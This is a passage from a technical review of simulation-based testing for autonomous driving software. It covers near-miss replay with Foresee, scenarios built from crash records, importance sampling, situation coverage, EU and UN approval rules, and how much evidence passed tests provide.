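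First, it searches the recording of a drive for vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres. It checks whether their paths crossed the car's path and, if not, varies the car's speed and turning rate slightly to see whether any of the resulting paths would have passed within 2 metres. It then ranks the risky moments by how likely they were to end in a collision.

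For each of the top moments, Foresee cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds and puts the car and the other road users back where they were when the clip began. It makes four variants of each clip by changing the nearest road user. It may swap a car for another model, swap a bicycle for a pedestrian, or give a vehicle a random steering angle. The prediction needs no training data because it uses only positions and motion.

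The researchers tested two driving agents based on neural networks, InterFuser and Transfuser, on 120 routes in CARLA. InterFuser completed 103 of the routes without a violation and Transfuser completed 111. Foresee chose moments from these passing drives. The researchers compared it with random selection and with SelfOracle, which looks for camera images that a neural network has trouble reconstructing, a sign that they differ from its training images. The table gives the results for 10-second clips and up to four moments per drive, averaged over three repetitions.

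| How the moments were chosen | Collisions in 1,811 short tests | Failure share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53 | 2.9% |
| SelfOracle | 88 | 4.9% |
| Foresee | 122 | 6.7% |

More than 93% of Foresee's tests still passed. The paper's headline failure rates are much higher, up to 34% for InterFuser, because they are collisions per risky moment, and each moment had about four tests. Foresee's main benefit is its short tests. A 10-second clip took about 30 seconds to simulate, partly because cars got stuck or waited at traffic lights. A full test in such simulators can take several minutes.

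To find out how many collisions Foresee missed, Naziri and colleagues also made clips around every second of InterFuser's drives. This exhaustive search took 66.5 hours and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours, or 40% of the collisions in 10% of the time. The clips in the exhaustive search overlapped, so some of its extra collisions were probably repeats, and Foresee may have missed less than 60% of the distinct collisions.

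The advantage was largely limited to InterFuser. With Transfuser, Foresee found 28 collisions and random choice found 21. The researchers rate this difference as very small relative to the variation between runs. A simpler version that selected every moment when another road user came close found 34 collisions, but it needed about twice as many clips.

It is also unclear how many of the collisions were the driving agent's fault. The nearest vehicle's steering angle could be anything from full left to full right, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the changes as slight. About three quarters of the collisions were side impacts with other vehicles, as one would expect if some of those vehicles swerved into the car. The counts do not separate collisions by fault. For AV-Fuzzer, excluding collisions that were not the tested system's fault reduced the count from 190 to zero.

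Some of the failures do point to real defects. In 144 short tests of Apollo, Foresee found 25 collisions and five cases in which the car got stuck. Most of the collisions were with objects such as walls, poles and benches. When another vehicle moved into the car's lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve and its controller overcorrected. The car then wobbled with growing force until it left the lane. The original drives had not shown this behaviour.

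Foresee can also run after a conventional generator. DriveFuzz, which changes whole scenes, found 33 failures of InterFuser over two rounds. Foresee took the tests that still passed after each round and found another 31 failures.

### Building scenes from real crashes

A set of generated collisions may not resemble the collisions that happen on roads. Song and colleagues compared DeepScenario's collisions with reports of self-driving car crashes in California. Individual generated collisions resembled real ones, but the two sets differed considerably in how often particular weather, lighting, road conditions and collision types appeared. A generator could start from crash reports instead.

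Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crash records from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. They removed the records with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were driving straight or turning, because their simulator, MetaDrive, could easily reproduce those movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original set.

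Many of the 235 crashes were similar. In 104 of them, both vehicles were driving straight through a junction without roadworks. The researchers therefore sorted the crashes into 20 groups by road type, movements and written description, and made one scene from each group. A language model rewrote the description to suit the simulator and then turned it into settings such as speeds and starting distances. If the scene did not cause a collision, the model adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together.

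In 17 of the 20 scenes, the road type, the movements and the presence or absence of roadworks matched the group. But the scenes are not faithful reconstructions, because the model replaced crashes that were unsuitable for testing the driving agent, such as some caused by the other driver, and invented a plausible crash when a record contained no useful description.

Four of the 20 scenes (20%) led to a collision before any adjustment. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 42%, and the study included no random scenes for comparison. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the other 16 scenes, in one case to 12 centimetres.

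All four collisions occurred in scenes with roadworks, including one where the language model had added them by mistake. The researchers saw that the driving agent, a simple rule-based program, reacted less to traffic cones than to vehicles and often hit the cones. The four failures may therefore share one cause. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, so a random sample of 20 would have included fewer than one on average. Grouping the crashes before selecting from them put three such scenes in the test set, which suggests that deliberate variety can matter more than copying the frequencies of real crashes.

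### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it must learn | What it saves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | Which scenes bring the car closest to failure | Passing tests in later rounds | Failures unlike the worst ones found so far |
| Surrogate | How close any scene comes to failure | Simulations with a clear predicted result | Failures wrongly predicted to pass |
| SimFusion | Where two simulators give the same verdict | Some of the slow simulations | Failures that the fast simulator cannot produce |
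| Foresee | Nothing in advance, but it needs recordings of passing drives | The uneventful parts of a drive | Failures that do not involve a nearby road user |
| Crash records | Common and rare crash patterns | Work on designing scenes by hand | Failures with no usable record |

The failure shares in these studies do not show which method is best. SimFusion's 60% includes drives in which the car merely came too close to a pedestrian, while Foresee's 6.7% counts only collisions. SimFusion also searched one type of scene repeatedly, whereas Foresee used varied routes through a town. Of the comparisons above, only SimFusion's experiment compared using a surrogate with choosing among simulators under the same search, scenes and time.

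The methods can also be combined. A crash record could supply the first scene for a guided search, which could divide its tests between two simulators and pass near misses to Foresee. But each step would add to the kinds of failure the tests miss. For example, if the fast simulator doesn't simulate sensor errors, its recordings will contain no near misses caused by them for Foresee to find.

Changes to the driving software would probably affect the methods differently. Surrogates and SimFusion, like the filters based on road shape, may need new training data after a substantial change. Foresee needs new recordings, but developers produce those anyway when they rerun their tests. Scenes from crash records remain usable, although adjustments made for the old version of the software may no longer bring the new version close to a collision.

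## Is a passed test really uninformative?

A passed test reveals no fault, but developers also run tests to learn how often the car fails, which situations it has been tested in and whether an update has broken something. Passed tests help with all three, though often less than one would expect from their number.

A pass is uninformative if the tester already knew the result. In SDC-Scissor's six-hour experiment, about 19% of the tests that the pre-trained filter skipped would have failed, so a skipped test was not certain to pass.

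### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees n passes and no failures, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The limit is the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

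p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 passes without a failure, the upper limit for the failure rate is 0.1%.

One more pass at that point lowers the limit only from 0.1% to 0.09997%. A single pass therefore adds very little evidence, but the 3,000 passes together are the only evidence that the rate is low. Passes also matter when some tests fail, because three failures are a 10% failure rate in 30 drives but only 0.1% in 3,000.

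Establishing a very low failure rate takes a very large number of passed tests. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, sets an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To support that figure with a death-free record alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving, or 2.4 billion drives of 45 seconds. A thousand machines simulating these drives in real time would take 3.4 years. Strictly speaking, the count would start again after every software update.

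### Why generated tests rarely meet the conditions

The rule requires the tests to be independent and to include each situation as often as it occurs in the driving that the result is meant to describe. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) includes both conditions when it defines a crash rate as the average over scenes drawn independently from the distribution of natural traffic.

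Guided search breaks the first condition, since 300 passes may come from a few dozen roads and close variants of them. A purely random generator avoids this problem, but its mix of roads still differs from the mix of real roads. For example, Swat produced 144 valid roads in an average run of the 2021 contest. If BeamNG.AI had passed all of them, the rule would have put its failure rate below 2.1%. On AsFault's roads, the same program failed 45% of its tests at the moderate setting. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but both figures could be right for the roads tested without being estimates for public roads.

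A car can also pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it continue without slowing down. It passes, but so would a car that ignores traffic lights. They call this false acceptance, and argue that a good test forces the car to change its behaviour in a way the tester can observe. This is a strong objection to relying on one pass, but a weaker one to relying on a large representative sample, which would also include red lights.

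A clean record on unusually hard tests gives a cautious limit for ordinary driving only if a car that passes a hard test would also pass the easier versions. Li and colleagues call this property rationality. They tested eight open autopilots and found that most lacked it. An autopilot may choose a different manoeuvre when a gap is wider, and that manoeuvre may fail.

### Weighting tests by real-world frequency

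A suite designed to make the car fail overstates the failure rate, which is the opposite problem from a suite of easy roads. If testers know how common each tested situation is in real driving, they can correct this by weighting the results. In the following invented example, another car cuts in sharply on 1% of real drives, but the tester devotes half of the suite to such drives.

| | Ordinary drives | Drives with a sharp cut-in |
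|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving | 99% | 1% |
| Share of the suite | 50% | 50% |
| Tests run | 500 | 500 |
| Tests failed | 1 | 100 |
| Weight (real share / suite share) | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Weighted failures | 1.98 | 2.00 |

The raw failure share is 101/1,000, or 10.1%. The weighted share is 3.98/1,000, or about 0.4%, so the raw figure is about 25 times too high. The one failure in ordinary driving adds about as much to the weighted share as the 100 failures with cut-ins combined.

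A filter would skip the ordinary drives, since 499 of the 500 passed. Without them, the tester would know that cut-ins add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but would have no estimate for the other 99% of driving. Even 500 passes would have been useful, because the rule of three would then put an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate in ordinary driving, and of about 0.8% on the overall rate if we take the cut-in figure as exact.

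This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average only if every situation that can occur and cause a failure has some chance of being in the suite. A filter that rejects every test predicted to pass violates this condition, because weighting cannot make up for tests that never run. Running a random tenth of the rejected tests and counting each ten times would meet the condition.

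### A test environment that causes crashes and corrects for them

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives in traffic. They built a simulation in which the vehicles around the tested car behave like recorded drivers. They then trained a neural network to decide when one of those vehicles should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the vehicles drive naturally.

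The weight of a drive is the probability of all the other vehicles' moves in natural traffic, divided by their probability in the test environment. For example, if a cut-in has a 1 in 10,000 probability in natural traffic at some moment and the network raises it to 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. A drive without a crash adds nothing to the weighted sum, but the researchers divide that sum by the total number of tests, which includes drives without a crash.

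The main simulation experiment used drives of 400 metres on a two-lane motorway.

| | Natural traffic | Trained environment |
|---|---|---|
| Drives simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per drive, unweighted | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Implied number of crashes | about 37 | about 10,000 |
| Drives needed for the target precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

After weighting, the crash rate in the trained environment agreed with the natural rate to within the target margin of error, which was 30% of the crash rate. The rates for different types of crash did too. The unweighted rate would have overstated the danger by a factor of about 20,000.

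Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the trained environment as in natural traffic, but the number of drives needed fell by a factor of only about 2,100. This is because crashes in the trained environment have unequal weights, so each provides less information than it would if all counted the same. Reaching the target precision takes about 30 crashes in natural traffic, or 190 million drives. In the trained environment, it takes about 290 crashes, or 91,000 drives.

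Even in an environment trained to cause crashes, 99.7% of the drives ended without one. When the researchers trained the network, they discarded 96% of the training drives and 99.8% of the time steps because these contained nothing that could teach it to cause a crash. They still had to count uneventful drives in the crash rate, so a drive that is useless for one purpose can be necessary for another.

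The method also cut the number of drives needed at a simulated German roundabout from 8.9 million to 3,760. When the researchers tested a second driving model without retraining the environment, they needed about a thousandth as many drives as in natural traffic. These counts exclude training.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles. The estimated crash rate reached the target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The track results deserve more caution than the simulation results because 156 tests could easily miss a rare type of crash with a large weight, and the estimate would then be too low while appearing precise. In simulation, the researchers could check their estimates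 against natural traffic, but on a track that check would require too many tests to be feasible.

The weights also cover only what the researchers modelled, mainly other vehicles and the shape of the road. The researchers suggest adding weather and other conditions later. To compute such weights for the lane-keeping generators, a tester would need to know how often each kind of road occurs in reality and how likely the generator was to produce it. That likelihood is hard to obtain for a guided search, because the chance of each new road depends on all the earlier results.

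### Passing tests as a record of coverage

A passed test counts toward situation coverage just as a failed one does. Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of situations in which the car has been tested. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) gives an example with 15 junction shapes and four types of road user, which makes 60 combinations to cover.

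A systematic generator can cover all 60 combinations with 60 tests. Sixty random tests would miss about 22 of them, and covering all 60 at random would take about 280 tests on average. Adding coverage is therefore a good reason to run a test that will probably pass.

Two researchers at the University of York examined whether better coverage also reveals more faults. They simulated a T-junction in CARLA with one other vehicle and varied the weather and the situation at the junction. The systematic generator, SitCov, tracks how often it has used each condition and favours the least used, while the random generator ignores earlier choices.

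The tested car had one camera and a neural network that recognised other vehicles. It made an emergency stop if it detected a vehicle with enough confidence, near enough to the middle of the image, and close enough to the car. The researchers introduced a fault into each of these three conditions. The faults were subtler than those in an earlier York study, and the researchers expected systematic coverage to do better with subtler faults.

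| Setting | Normal value | Earlier study's fault | Subtler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to accept a detection | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Part of the image that counts, where 0 and 1 are the edges | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |

Systematic coverage did no better than random generation. Without added faults, the two generators found similar numbers of failures in two of three runs, and random generation found many more in the other. With the subtler faults, random generation found more failures overall, although the results for the second fault were close.

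The experiment is too small to show that random generation is better. It also counted failing tests rather than detected faults, and the car sometimes failed even without an added fault. With the third fault, which delayed braking, SitCov found 27 failures, fewer than with the normal software. Braking later should not make a car safer, so chance probably had a large effect on these counts. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may be responsible.

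Still, two earlier York studies reached a similar result. Systematic generation covered more of the possible situations in the same computing time but was not significantly better at finding faults. One reason may be that a combination counts as covered after a single test. If the car fails in 10% of the versions of a combination, one test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of finding it, testers need 29 tests of that combination, or 1,740 tests for all 60 combinations.

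Coverage is more useful as evidence that testing was thorough. Proma and Alexander argue that a search guided by the severity of failures makes thoroughness hard to claim in a formal argument for a system's safety. Such a search may have spent all its time on one junction where failures were severe. A record of passes and failures across all 60 combinations at least shows what has been tested.

This means little unless the categories are detailed enough. Cui and colleagues also measure coverage of pairs of features, because a car may handle an intersection and a cut-in separately but fail when they occur together. Even then, a car may still fail in a category that the tests have covered. Li and colleagues point out that coverage relies on determinacy, the condition that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one starting state would also complete it if it started from any state along the way.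 Most of their eight autopilots did not satisfy this condition either.

### What approval rules require

The EU's rules treat successful drives as part of the evidence for approval. The European Commission divides scenarios into three kinds: nominal (ordinary and not critical), critical (such as rare events or blinding sunlight), and failures of the vehicle or its driving system. Manufacturers must use a minimum list of scenarios, where applicable, including lane changes, junctions, and pedestrians crossing. They must also generate scenarios to cover other "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and document their method.

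The safety targets require a manufacturer to show that its system is no riskier than human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, and failing tests alone cannot show either.

The wording on coverage is less exact. Authorities "may" assess results by setting minimum coverage thresholds. The cases selected for the approval tests must provide "sufficient test coverage" of scenarios, settings and environmental influences, but the clause gives no figure. The manufacturer must also show that the vehicle is safe in conditions the tests leave out.

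Some of the required tests are very different from those in the generator contests. A lane-keeping test must last at least five minutes and include a vehicle swerving ahead and another driving close alongside. In another, the car must drive over a harmless object such as a manhole lid without braking harder than 5 m/s². Cut-in tests must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions, so a collision in one of them isn't automatically a fault.

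Simulation can contribute to approval but cannot be the only basis for it. Under the rules, a simulator's credibility depends on its capability, accuracy, correctness, ease of use and fitness for purpose. An authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on tracks and roads. Thousands of passes in BeamNG would therefore be weak evidence for approval unless the manufacturer had shown that the simulator predicts how its real car drives.

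*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept these general scenario rules and added tests for automated valet parking. In one test, the tester takes the smallest road user that the system can detect and puts it somewhere such as behind a curve or at the end of a ramp. The car must stop and then continue when the way is clear.

The United Nations takes a similar approach. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Passed tests from a credible simulator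 can support a safety case, but the number of failures a generator found cannot do so by itself.

### A test that passes today may fail tomorrow

A passing test gives developers a baseline for the next version of the software. If the same test fails after an update, they have reason to suspect the update, especially if the failure recurs when they rerun the test. If nobody ran the test on the old version, they cannot tell whether the problem is new.

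A filter trained on the old version can miss tests that passed before an update but fail after it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 tests failed before the update and 600 passed. A filter selects 80% of the failed tests and 30% of the passed ones, roughly the rates that Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues measured for logistic regression, which gives 320 + 180 = 500 tests. After the update, ten of the tests that used to pass fail. If the filter selects these at the same rate as other passed tests, it includes three and skips seven. A random selection of 500 tests would include five of the ten on average.

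So a filter that is good at finding failures can be worse than random selection at finding new ones. In this example, most of the tests it selects had already failed, and rerunning them mainly shows whether the update fixed anything.

How serious this is depends on the update. If the update makes the car slightly more aggressive everywhere, the first tests to fail will be those the car had barely passed, and the filter may already rate those roads as risky. But if the update introduces a steering error on gentle bends, the new failures will be on roads that the filter rates as safe.

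None of the filtering studies discussed here measured this across successive versions of a driving agent, but Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues plan to if new versions of their two agents appear. Their filters transferred poorly from one agent to the other, but those agents differ from each other far more than most successive versions would.

The York experiment compared normal software with versions that contained known faults, and a similar comparison could measure how well a filter catches new failures. Researchers could train the filter on the normal version, introduce a fault, run every test again, and count how many of the new failures the filter would have selected. Meanwhile, a developer can reduce the risk of missing a failure by running a different tenth of the skipped tests after each update, which would check all of them within ten updates.

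### The value of a pass depends on the purpose

| Purpose | What a passing test contributes | What a tester can reasonably skip |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | At most a near miss worth investigating | Tests that are very likely to pass |
| Estimating risk | Evidence of a low failure rate, if the test's real-world frequency is known | A random share of the common situations, with higher weights for the rest |
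| Showing coverage | A record that the car handled a situation once | Repeats of situations with many tests already |
| Catching regressions | A baseline for the next version | Tests that the update cannot affect, if anyone can identify them |

Calling a passed test uninformative is fair for the first purpose but misleading for the others. Even so, many passes add almost nothing to an estimate of risk on public roads, because the test road has no real counterpart, and repeating the test doesn't change that.

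A tester can mix random tests with tests chosen by a filter and still find nearly as many failures. In eight hours, one machine can run 640 drives of 45 seconds. If the filter's tests fail 65% of the time and random ones 41%, as in the six-hour experiment, running only the filter's tests finds about 416 failures. Replacing 100 of them with random tests reduces that to about 392, a loss of 6%. The random tests let the tester estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share of the generator's tests fail, and they include the kinds of road the filter would have rejected.
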